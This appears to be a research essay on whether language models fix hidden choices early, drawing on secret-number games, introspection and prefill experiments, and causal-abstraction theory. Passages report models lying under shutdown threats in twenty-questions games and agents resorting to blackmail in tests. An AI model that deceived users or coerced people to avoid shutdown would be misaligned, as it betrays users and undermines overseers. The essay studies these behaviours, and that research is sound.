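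At a temperature of 0.1, one could nearly say that the prompt fixes the model's number as 7, though the model still denied 7 in about a tenth of the trials. The questions also named each number directly, so a habit of agreeing to 7 would give the same results even if the model represented no number until a question mentioned one. A model that held 7 would also have to say no if asked whether its number was even. Researchers could test this, and could probe the hidden states for the number before the first question.

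The definition of hidden-state consistency has a second loophole. It requires all the replies to fit "some fixed secret", but if we apply it to one finished game at a time, an agent can satisfy it without ever having fixed a secret.

### A host with no secret

An example of such an agent is the number-guessing host without a secret, which Kocakir and Ugurdag compared with an honest host. Their game is Bulls-and-Cows, which is similar to Mastermind. The secret is a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero, so there are $9 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 27{,}216$ possibilities. After each guess, the host says how many digits are right and in the right place (+) and how many are right but in the wrong place (−). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

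Let $C_t$ be the set of numbers that fit all the answers up to turn $t$. On each turn, the host without a secret picks a number at random from $C_{t-1}$, scores the guess against it, and forgets it. The forgotten number fits all the answers so far, so $C_t$ is never empty and the host never contradicts itself. If the user gives up after turn $t$, the host names a random number from $C_t$.

The probability that it gives a particular answer is the share of remaining numbers that would produce that answer, $|C_t|/|C_{t-1}|$. For a fixed series of guesses, the probability of a whole series of answers is therefore

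$$\frac{|C_1|}{|C_0|} \times \frac{|C_2|}{|C_1|} \times \cdots \times \frac{|C_T|}{|C_{T-1}|} = \frac{|C_T|}{27{,}216}.$$

An honest host that draws its secret at random gives the same answers whenever the secret is one of the $|C_T|$ numbers that fit them. The principle of deferred decisions implies that this happens with the same probability.

Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated 400 games against an honest host, with a guesser who always tries a number that is still possible. The host without a secret would produce the same figures. In its case, they also show how open the number that it will eventually reveal still is:

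| Answers given | Median count of numbers that still fit | Uncertainty about the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,216 | 14.7 bits |
| 1 | 3,864 | 11.9 bits |
| 2 | 542 | 9.1 bits |
| 3 | 53.5 | 5.7 bits |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0 bits |

Suppose such a game ends with the host revealing 73685. At the start, the host was in the same state as in all its other games, and any of the 27,216 numbers could still have become the secret. We can say that the host chose 73685 before the first guess, and every answer will be consistent with this, but only a prophecy variable could supply the number at that point. This case is clearer than the couplet because the host favours no number at the start and carries none from one turn to the next, whereas the couplet's hidden states at the newline already favoured "rabbit" and "habit".

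In this account, the early choice can't move to the end of the game, because the first answer is visible and already depends on the secret. A different account avoids prophecy by giving the host a set of remaining numbers instead of a single number. The conversation so far always determines that set. Lamport and Merz made the same kind of change when they replaced the queue's ordered list with a partial order.

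Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated an "evil" host, which always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. It never contradicts itself either, so after every game we can name a secret number that it might have had from the start. But its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average, compared with 5.92 for the honest host. A prophecy variable can make each game look like an honest one, but the distribution of games still differs from the honest host's. A user might notice the difference over many games, but couldn't prove it from a single one.

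Baldelli and colleagues' branches would expose both hosts. After the same conversation, the evil host might give consistent answers down each branch, but it would have no reason to reveal in one branch the number that it confirms in another. (If it broke every tie in a fixed way, however, its reveal would be a function of the prefix, and it could in principle answer direct questions to match.)

### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

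Real chatbots do much worse than the host without a secret. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT Voice, in Turkish, each in a new chat. A web page chose guesses that fitted every answer so far and read them aloud. ChatGPT said at the start of every game that it had picked a number.

| Game | Numbers that fit after each answer | What ChatGPT said when asked for its number |
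|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864; 186; 3; 0 | 12450 |
| 2 | 3,864; 186; 18; 2; 0 | 46780 |
| 3 | 7,020; 1,082; 220; 30; 0 | 63751 |
| 4 | 6,864; 810; 167; 20; 2; 1; 0 | 34785 |
| 5 | 1,272; 159; 20; 5; 2; 0 | It had forgotten the number |

In every game, ChatGPT's answers eventually ruled out all 27,216 possible numbers. In the fourth game, its first six answers left only 73685 possible. The web page then guessed 73685. The only consistent reply was that the guess was correct, but ChatGPT gave it a score of +2. The numbers ChatGPT named at the end of the games each contradicted between four and eight of its answers.

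The set of possible numbers shrank at a normal rate until the first contradiction, so the early answers looked like those of an honest host. To estimate how often ChatGPT took the history into account, Kocakir and Ugurdag compared its games with those of simulated hosts that take it into account on a fixed share of turns and ignore it on the rest. A share of about 30% fitted best, and anything up to 60% was plausible. Even a simulated host that takes the history into account on 95% of turns contradicts itself in 12% of games.

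A prophecy variable can supply an early choice only if some early choice fits the whole game. No number fits the whole of any of these games, so a prophecy variable can't supply one here, and ChatGPT can't have picked a number and honestly scored every guess against it.

The contradictions alone don't prove that ChatGPT had no number, because a host with a number could score guesses badly, as GPT-4o did with the comparisons. In game 5, ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row, which suggests that it wasn't scoring the guesses at all. The stronger evidence depends on whether the system kept private text between turns. If it didn't, any number ChatGPT held would have to be a function of the conversation, and there is no sign that it used such a function. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that OpenAI hasn't documented whether the voice product keeps such text.

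### Can a model tell what it meant to say?

Some experiments at Anthropic appear to show the opposite, because the model seems to check its words against an earlier intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a Claude model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, the experimenter inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its response. (Inserting text this way is called prefilling.) The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

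The model could work this out by rereading the conversation and estimating afresh what it would have said, or by using the prediction its hidden states already contained before the word appeared. To test the second possibility, the experimenter added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

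The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Two controls support the second explanation. Vectors for unrelated words didn't have the same effect, and neither did the right vector when added after the inserted word, at the question about intention. The model can therefore use information from earlier hidden states, and not just the text, to judge whether a response was its own. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and occurred at lower rates in many of the other models.

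An intention in this sense is still a function of the prefix. If the model would say "flour" 60% of the time and "oven" 40% of the time after a given sentence, its earlier hidden states can show that "oven" was likely, but not that the model had chosen it. The experiment shows that later computation uses an earlier prediction, but not whether that prediction had settled on one word.

A related experiment gives a reason to be careful with the model's explanations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated another test from the same Anthropic work, this time on large open models. The models could notice an added vector but could not reliably identify what it represented, and they often named a common, concrete concept instead. In the prefill test, the control with unrelated words makes it unlikely that the result came from a general sense that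 something was odd. But Claude's explanations of why it thought of "bread" are not evidence of what happened.

Models may also recognise inserted text from its style. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to look for unnatural phrasing and abrupt changes in style, which are visible in the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models for an immediate verdict with no written reasoning, but a model can still compare styles internally. A model can therefore give a correct verdict in such tests without having stored any intention. The vector experiment is more informative because it changes the earlier hidden states without changing the text.

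### Writing the choice down

The most direct way for a model to make a choice early is to write it where the model will read it again. Reasoning models could write a secret in the text they produce before answering. Many systems delete this text at the end of each turn, but newer interfaces can keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default.

Baldelli and colleagues saw the effect of deletion in Gemini 3. A summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an "A", it answered no, and its reasoning now referred to "JUNGLE". The model had made a real early choice, which the system then discarded. A history variable would be enough to recover "GALAXY", because the model chose that word in the past. However, the answer "no" contradicts "GALAXY", so the rest of the game depended on a new choice.

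Keeping the reasoning, or giving the model private notes that it rewrites each turn, solves most of the problem in hangman:

| Share of hangman games passed | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model decides to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |

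The private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. The last row shows that giving the model a place to write helps only if the model uses it. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, left the pass rate at 14% or below. They had nothing useful to retrieve because nobody had stated the word in the conversation.

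The sampler chooses the word at random on the first turn. Once the word is in the notes, it is part of the prefix, so later answers can depend on it. In the terms used for the couplet, the model has become an early-choice program.

A denial also means something different when the model has already recorded its choice. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) played twenty questions with three models at temperature 0 and copied each game into branches that asked about different objects. They instructed the model to state its selected object in a separate field on every turn, so the choice was already in the text. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied every remaining object.

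With no threat, none of the models denied every object. When told they would be shut down if they lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 26.7% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. In Huang and colleagues' game, many models also denied every number, but they had no recorded number to lie about. Calling both results deception would confuse a false statement about a choice with a false statement that a choice exists. Even with a recorded object, the measure doesn't distinguish a model that lies about its object from one that writes down a different object in each branch.

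In Kocakir and Ugurdag's solution, ordinary software, rather than the model, draws the secret $s$. It also draws a long random string $\rho$, stores both, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together, $h = \text{SHA256}(\rho \,\|\, s)$. The software scores each guess, and the model only reads out the result. At the end, the software reveals $s$ and $\rho$ so the user can check that they match the fingerprint. If the fingerprint covered only $s$, the user could find the secret during the game by computing the fingerprints of all 27,216 possible numbers.

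The secret is fixed for the system as a whole, since the software never changes it. But the model's hidden states don't determine it, because the model has received only the fingerprint and the scores. So whether a choice is open can depend on how much of the system we include in its state.

### Drawing the randomness first

Another approach gives the network some randomness before it writes, and training determines how the network uses it. François Fleuret of Meta's research group FAIR observes in *The Free Transformer* (2025) that an ordinary transformer's only decisions are its choices of tokens. His example is a model that writes both positive and negative film reviews. Like the late-choice program for the couplet, it samples a few words, infers from them which kind of review it is writing, and continues accordingly.

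A small calculation shows what this involves. Suppose a fair coin $Z$ lands on 0 or 1, and each token copies $Z$ correctly with probability 0.9. A program that knows $Z = 1$ writes 1 with probability 0.9 every time. A program that doesn't know $Z$ has to estimate it from the tokens. It writes the first token with even odds. If that token is 1, then $Z$ is probably 1 too, and the next token is 1 with probability

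$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If the second token is 0, the evidence cancels out and the odds are even again. Both programs produce the same distribution of sequences, but the second requires a harder calculation, and Fleuret argues that a few misleading tokens can make its later output go wrong.

At each token position, the Free Transformer adds to its middle layer a random value drawn from 65,536 equally likely options. During training, a second network called an encoder reads the whole text and selects values that help reproduce it. A penalty limits how much information these values can carry, since otherwise the encoder could copy the text into them. When the model generates text, it doesn't use the encoder and draws the values at random.

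Fleuret tested this on strings of 64 underscores in which a block of eight identical letters appears at a random place, with occasional exclamation marks as noise. When the random values could carry almost no information, the model behaved like an ordinary transformer. When they could carry more, they encoded the block's position, so strings generated with the same values had the block in nearly the same place. As the limit was loosened further, they encoded the noise as well, and eventually the entire string, and the model then generated incorrect strings.

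This shows that a random value can determine something the tokens would otherwise have determined, but not that the block's location is fixed before the model writes the first character. Each position has its own random value, and the output at one position can't depend on the values at later positions. The value at position 35 might mean "start the block here", in which case the location would not be fixed until the model reached that position. One could test this by keeping only the first few values the same across a group of strings and checking whether the block still appeared in the same place.

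The randomness can also go into the prompt. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that each began with a meaningless random string, called a seed. Given new seeds at test time, the models produced varied answers even under greedy decoding, where only the seed differed between runs.

One of their tasks resembles a pun whose last word connects two earlier ones, as in "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The model has learned a network of parents and children, and must write two children followed by the parent they share. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but ordinary training gives the model no practice in this. It always sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it learns to look up what they have in common. Without choosing a parent in advance, it must learn which children can follow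 which others. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, compared with about 1,000 parent–child links.

In these tasks, seeds did as well as ordinary sampling, and sometimes better, at producing valid, varied and new answers. Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that a seed lets the model work out one plan, whereas an ordinary model has to keep track of many possible plans and average over them at every token. They say they don't understand why arbitrary seeds work, and they don't know how well the method would work on realistic text. The method also requires special training. For their smaller model, the advantage on two of the tasks depended on a common setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens.

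A seed and greedy decoding determine the parent before the model writes its first word. But the model may not have committed to the parent by then, because it might compute it only after writing the children. A probe on the hidden states at the end of the seed could test whether they already encode the parent, and patching those states between seeds could test whether the choice of children depends on the parent.

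## Can causal abstraction handle a variable that is fixed later?

Researchers who patch a hidden state can use causal abstraction to decide whether the result fits their account of the model. It treats the network and the account as two causal models, each made up of variables and rules for computing them from one another. The network's variables are the numbers in its hidden states, while an account of how the model writes a couplet might use variables such as "the rhyme word" and "the adjective". The account is an abstraction of the network if changing one of the account's variables has the same effect as making the matching change to the network.

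Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this precise with an alignment, which has two parts. One part assigns each high-level variable $X$ its own set of network variables. These sets can't overlap, and the account ignores any network variables left over. The other part is a function for each $X$ that turns the numbers in its set into a value, such as "night". Together, these functions give a map $\tau$ from states of the network $\mathcal{L}$ to states of the account $\mathcal{H}$. They also determine which change $\omega(i)$ to the account corresponds to a change $i$ to the network. The account is an abstraction if, for every change $i$ that has a counterpart,

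$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where the subscript marks the state that each model reaches after the change. In other words, altering the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the alteration and applying it to the account.

Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because a neural network is a deterministic function. This works for a single pass through a language model, which always gives the same next-token probabilities for the same prefix. The natural extension to sampled text is to require that the high-level causal model and the language model give the same distribution of results after every pair of matching changes.

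### Swapping partial sums

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the usual test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose we think that it first computes $x + y$, holds that sum at some location, and then adds $z$. We run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Then we run the base input again, but replace whatever is at that location with what was there in the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses lead to other outputs:

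| What the location supplies to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| $x$ | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + y$ | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching plus a prediction of the resulting output. The first row of the table covers a location from which a probe could read $x + y$ perfectly even though the network never uses the information there.

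The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the account give the same output after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{s}(b)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $\mathcal{L}_s(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A high-level variable may not have neurons of its own, so researchers often rotate the hidden state and swap only some of the rotated coordinates. They train the rotation to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

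Trained networks often fall between the rows of the table. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4 of 12, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, the account that adds $x$ and $y$ first was more accurate than accounts that start with another pair, but still only partly accurate.

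### Matching when left alone and matching when altered

Refinement requires only that the description allow every visible run of the system, and it does not involve intervening on the system. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar limiting case for their score, interchange intervention accuracy. If the source input is always the same as the base input, each swap replaces a state with itself, and the score becomes ordinary accuracy on inputs and outputs.

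Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) also compare the two ideas in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. They use "refinement" to mean adding internal detail to a model while keeping its overall function, which isn't quite its meaning in program verification. They stress that causal abstraction is a stronger relation than the reverse of refinement, because interventions have to match as well.

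An account that needs a prophecy variable can therefore be a valid refinement without being a valid causal abstraction, because the variable guarantees nothing about what happens when an experimenter changes the run partway through.

### Forcing the next word

The two couplet programs show how this can go wrong. They produce the same lines with the same probabilities, but the early-choice program draws the rhyme first, while the late-choice program, like any language model, draws the adjective first. Suppose an experimenter overrides the adjective so that it is always "bright".

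In the early-choice program, the rhyme already exists when the override happens, so "night" keeps its probability of 0.70. In the language model, the forced word joins the prefix. The hidden states that follow are exactly those that would have followed a sampled "bright", so the probability of "night" is

$$P(\text{night} \mid do(\text{bright})) = P(\text{night} \mid \text{bright}) = \frac{0.14}{0.41} \approx 0.34.$$

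The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone has imposed. These are the probabilities of "night" in each case:

| | Adjective unknown | "dark" sampled | "dark" forced | "bright" sampled | "bright" forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-choice program | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Language model | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The rows agree in every case where nobody intervenes. The experimenter is in much the same position as the scheduler that exploited an unfinished read of a shared register.

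*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same difference using two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, it picks one at random. But if it treats its own pick as though the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that it will win. Its uninformed pick is no evidence about where the prize already was, so its real chance of winning is one half.

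Ortega and colleagues add that the answer would be different if the pick came first and determined where the prize went. The language model's couplet has this structure, so treating a forced "bright" as evidence about the rhyme isn't a mistake. It would be a mistake only if the model had already chosen a rhyme.

The calculation holds for any language model whose only source of chance is token sampling. If the prefix had settled the rhyme as "night", the probability of "night" would be 1 before the adjective and after any adjective the model could sample, so forcing one of those adjectives would not change it. Forcing a word that the model might have written anyway gives the same information as sampling many lines and looking at those that contain the word.

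Forcing a word that the model would never write is a different test, and its results are harder to interpret. *Thought Branches* reports that in decision-making tasks, such edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. It recommends sampling until the model itself produces text with the desired property. This is easy for "bright", which appears in 41% of lines.

A language model that first wrote its rhyme in its private reasoning, and kept to it, would behave like the early-choice program. Forcing "bright" in the poem would then leave "night" at 70%.

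*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For causal abstraction, it lists the assumption that representations still correspond to high-level variables under intervention. In the couplet, the early-choice account fits ordinary text perfectly, but this assumption fails as soon as someone forces a word.

### Where in the network could the rhyme go?

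Let $V$ be the word that ends the line. In the early-choice account, $V$ influences the adjective and then appears at the end. To test this account as a causal abstraction, we have to align $V$ with some part of the network.

The natural place to locate the rhyme variable is the newline, where the choice occurs in the account. But the rhyme is not yet decided there, so no function of the hidden states at the newline gives the right value in every run. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar failure, in which two inputs produce the same representation but need different high-level readings, and write that "the causal abstraction relationship simply wouldn't hold". Here a single prompt is enough to cause the failure, because it produces the same hidden states at the newline in every run, and the rhyme depends on tokens sampled later.

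An alignment doesn't have to interpret every possible state, but Geiger and colleagues count the abstraction equation as false if the map is undefined for a state that actually occurs. The equation would therefore be false if we left $V$ without a value when the rhyme is open. Every swap of newline states could still succeed. Suppose another first line allows only "night". We could read its newline state as $V$ = "night" and patch that state into the open couplet. The model might then behave just like the early-choice program with "night" chosen, writing "dark" 80% of the time and always ending in "night". Such swaps would show that the newline can carry a settled rhyme, but not that it carries one in the unaltered couplet. The "green" injections into Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence of the same kind.

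A swap may also succeed through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) identifies features that look causal under intervention but get their effect through spurious pathways. Critics had raised a related worry about interventions that exploit directions the network normally ignores, though others reply that using those directions isn't wrong in itself.

A more powerful way of reading the newline wouldn't help either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment may use functions of unlimited complexity, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. One of the main conditions is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. But the theorem covers only deterministic algorithms, whose variables are all functions of the input. An open $V$ isn't a function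 of the input, so even an unlimited alignment would receive the same numbers whether $V$ is later fixed as "night" or "light".

The theorem does apply to a different variable, the word that the model would end on under greedy decoding. The prompt determines that word, so a complex enough alignment could find it at the newline even if the network had not computed it. Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With non-linear alignments, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they couldn't do the task. A perfect score for the greedy rhyme would therefore mean little unless the researchers had restricted the alignment, for example to rotations.

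Aligning $V$ with the final word gives $V$ the right value in every run, but that position comes too late. Setting $V$ to "light" in the account lowers the probability of "dark" from 0.59 to 0.10, but changing the final word in the network can't affect the adjective, because no position can draw on later ones. Aligning $V$ with the adjective's position also fails, because the model has already written the adjective by then and the rhyme may still be undecided.

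*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) rules out the alternative of spreading $V$ across the newline and the final word. Under its definition, a variable outside a group can't depend on one member of the group and influence another. The adjective depends on the newline and influences the final word, so it would have to join the group. $V$ would then contain the adjective and could no longer explain it.

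Geiger and colleagues allow causal models with loops, which can arise when an abstraction merges variables. So we could let $V$ and the adjective determine each other. Suppose "dark" always goes with "night" and "bright" with "light". The two rules then have two solutions and don't determine which one occurs. This model describes which lines are consistent, but not how the network comes to write one of them.

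### Keeping the odds instead of the word

One repair is to replace the chosen word with the probability of each word. Let $q$ be the probability of "night" at the newline. The prefix determines $q$, so no information from the future is necessary. The account then gives the probability of "dark" as

$$P(\text{dark}) = 0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q),$$

and after "dark" it updates $q$ to

$$q' = \frac{0.8\,q}{0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}.$$

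After "bright", it uses 0.2 and 0.9 instead of 0.8 and 0.1. With $q = 0.7$, these rules reproduce all the language model's figures, including those for forced words.

They also make predictions about swaps. Suppose another prompt has $q = 0.3$, and we patch its newline state into the first prompt:

| | Before the swap ($q = 0.7$) | After the swap ($q = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dark" | 0.59 | 0.31 |
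| Probability of "night" after "dark" | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Probability of "night" after "bright" | 0.34 | 0.09 |

These predictions assume that later words get the odds only from the newline. If "dark" became rarer after the swap but the last two rows stayed the same, the newline would influence the adjective but not the rhyme, and the account would be wrong.

The repair requires sampling many lines per swap, because a single line can't confirm a probability. Even with 100 lines, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The variable is also more complicated, since for a real couplet it would need a probability for every plausible rhyme. The network may not update those probabilities by this rule or any other simple one.

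A plain set of candidates, such as "night" and "light", is easier to handle, but it is the same for both prompts in the table, so it can't explain why the swap has any effect. Both versions also lose what made the original account appealing, the claim that the model picked one particular word.

### Waiting, or adding the dice

We could instead keep $V$ as a single word and delay it until the word is fixed, much as stuttering variables delayed a step of the averaging device. The account then becomes the late-choice program, which gives the right answer for every forced adjective.

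But on this account, an experimenter has nothing to change at the newline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, injecting "green" there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. An account in which the variable gets its value only from the final word leaves out that influence.

How long we need to wait also varies from line to line. If we count the rhyme as settled once its probability reaches 90%, it settles as soon as the model writes "dark", but after "bright" it stays open until the last word. An alignment assigns $V$ one fixed part of the network, so it can't match a choice that settles at different positions in different lines.

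*Heads or Tails* (2025) handles sampling differently, by treating a language model as a causal model whose outside inputs are the prompt tokens and one random number between 0 and 1 for each generated token. These inputs together determine the text. We can then define $V$ before the line begins as the ending that the random numbers will produce, and align it with those numbers.

This works for interventions on $V$. To set $V$ to "light", we draw new random numbers from those that lead to "light". The adjective is then "dark" 10% of the time, as in the early-choice program.

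It doesn't work for interventions on the adjective. Suppose the output is "night" whenever the last random number is below the probability of "night". That probability is 0.95 after "dark" and 0.34 after "bright", so any number between the two gives "night" after "dark" and "light" after "bright". If the experimenter forces "bright" in every run, 36% of all runs switch from "night" to "light". No other way of assigning the random numbers could switch fewer, because the share of "night" has to fall from 70% to 34%. In the early-choice program, none would switch.

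As with Gumbel noise, the network never receives these numbers, and the ending of each altered run depends on how we assign them to tokens. Adding the noise lets us apply the theory's deterministic definitions, but it doesn't cause an open choice to be made any earlier.

### Different accounts for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues let the account change with the input. Their combined model uses whichever simple account fits a given input, or an account with no internal variables if none fits well enough. That account can't be wrong about the network's internal workings because it doesn't describe them. The researchers therefore report both the share of inputs that receive an account with internal variables and the accuracy of those accounts under interchange interventions. Requiring higher accuracy leaves fewer inputs explained.

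For couplets, we could use the early-choice account when the first line allows only one sensible rhyme, and the odds or the late-choice account otherwise. This seems reasonable, since some prompts probably settle the rhyme. But the early-choice account would explain nothing about prompts that leave the rhyme open, and the rhyme was open in the one couplet for which Lindsey and colleagues published the distribution of endings.

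*Bucketing the Good Apples* sorts inputs by how well swaps between pairs of them match a causal account, then looks for what distinguishes the well-explained inputs from the rest. The same method could test whether the early-choice account of rhyming does best on first lines with few possible rhymes.

The sorting can only use information available when the supposed choice happens. If we group lines by whether they end in "night" or "light", the early-choice account will appear to fit both groups, but we'll have used the final word to decide which account applies at the newline. $V$ was prophecy-like because it used later information in the same way.

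### Accepting a blurred variable

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with high-level variables that discard relevant detail. Most definitions of causal abstraction rule out such variables, because two low-level values with different effects can't share a high-level label. Xia and Bareinboim call this rule the abstract invariance condition.

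In Xia and Bareinboim's example, two insurance plans are cheap. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. An analyst who records only that a plan is "cheap" can't say what would happen if a customer switched to a cheap plan. Xia and Bareinboim treat "cheap" as a random mixture of the two plans, so the answer depends on their proportions. One company sells four of the better cheap plan for every one of the worse, so its success rate is 74%. The other company sells them in the opposite proportions, and its rate is 26%.

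*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this approach to image generators. It marks the high-level variables that merge values with different effects, so the analysis can account for them.

On its own, a lossy abstraction doesn't solve the problem of the open rhyme. In the insurance example, two low-level values share one label, whereas at the newline a single low-level state would have to be given two labels, "night" and "light", and averaging over states can't separate them. The method could help if we first replaced the chosen word with a coarse label such as "leans toward night". That label might cover prompts with a 55% chance of "night" and prompts with a 95% chance. Setting it would mean drawing a newline state at random from all those prompts, so the predicted effect would depend on which prompts the researcher had collected.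 The account would be simpler than one with exact odds, but it would predict the average effect over many prompts better than the effect on any one prompt.

### How a finished text can mislead

An attribution graph starts from a token the model produced and traces its causes back through one finished text, so it can make a choice that was still open look settled.

Suppose the model writes two lines from the same prompt, one ending in "night" and the other in "light". The hidden states at the newline are identical in both runs and may represent both words. A graph traced back from "night" will include the "night" features at the newline, and one traced back from "light" will include the "light" features in the same state. Each graph alone suggests that the model had already selected the word it ended up writing, but they can't both be right, because the two runs share that state.

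The graph also treats the words in between as given. If the first line contains "dark", the graph explains why "night" followed, which had a probability of 95%. It doesn't include the draw that produced "dark", which had a 41% chance of going the other way. The analysis leaves out the uncertainty at the newline because the finished text has already resolved it.

Lindsey and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting the features for "habit" as well as "rabbit" and by sampling new lines after intervening. Someone who saw only the path from the newline to "rabbit" could easily miss that 78% of lines generated without intervention ended in another word. Researchers could guard against this mistake by sampling several endings from one prefix and tracing each one. A feature that appears in every graph may represent something the prefix has settled, such as the rhyme sound. Features that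 appear only when the line ends in their own word are more likely to be candidates.

The same mistake is possible with written reasoning. *Thought Branches* examines tests in which a model acting as an agent sometimes resorts to blackmail. When the researchers resampled the model's reasoning, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it went on to blackmail someone, though a reader of a single transcript could easily take such a sentence as the motive.

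### Does a good account need prophecy at all?

One could object that prophecy variables are needed only because the early-choice account is a bad one. Every hidden state is a function of the prefix, so an account whose variables are also functions of the prefix doesn't depend on later output. At least one such account always exists, because the circuit itself qualifies. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Lamport and Merz likewise preferred to change the high-level description of a program where they could.

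This objection is right that prophecy can always be avoided, but the account without it may be harder to understand. Suppose a line has ten words that can each take one of two forms, and each depends only on the rhyme. The early-choice program needs 21 numbers, one for the rhyme and two for each word. A late-choice program that lists a probability for every possible prefix needs 2,047. People may reasonably prefer to say "it chose a rhyme and wrote to fit it" even if no such choice took place.

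But the comparison makes the early-choice account look better than it should. A program that stores the odds of each rhyme also needs only 21 numbers, plus one rule for updating the odds after each word. It produces the same lines as the early-choice program, but only it matches the language model when someone forces a word. The extra complexity is small here, though it would grow with more candidate rhymes and with words that depended on one another.

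The early-choice account can be a harmless shorthand for describing finished texts that nobody has altered. The account with the odds is worth its extra rule when a researcher wants to predict what a model will do after a word is edited or a state is patched. It is still only a hypothesis about the network, and it would have to pass the same interchange tests as any other account. Neither simplicity nor accuracy can be the only standard, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance accuracy against the complexity of the alignment once they allowed non-linear alignments. A researcher comparing the two accounts should therefore give them equally simple alignments. Otherwise, an account could pass the tests because its alignment is complicated rather than because it describes the network correctly.
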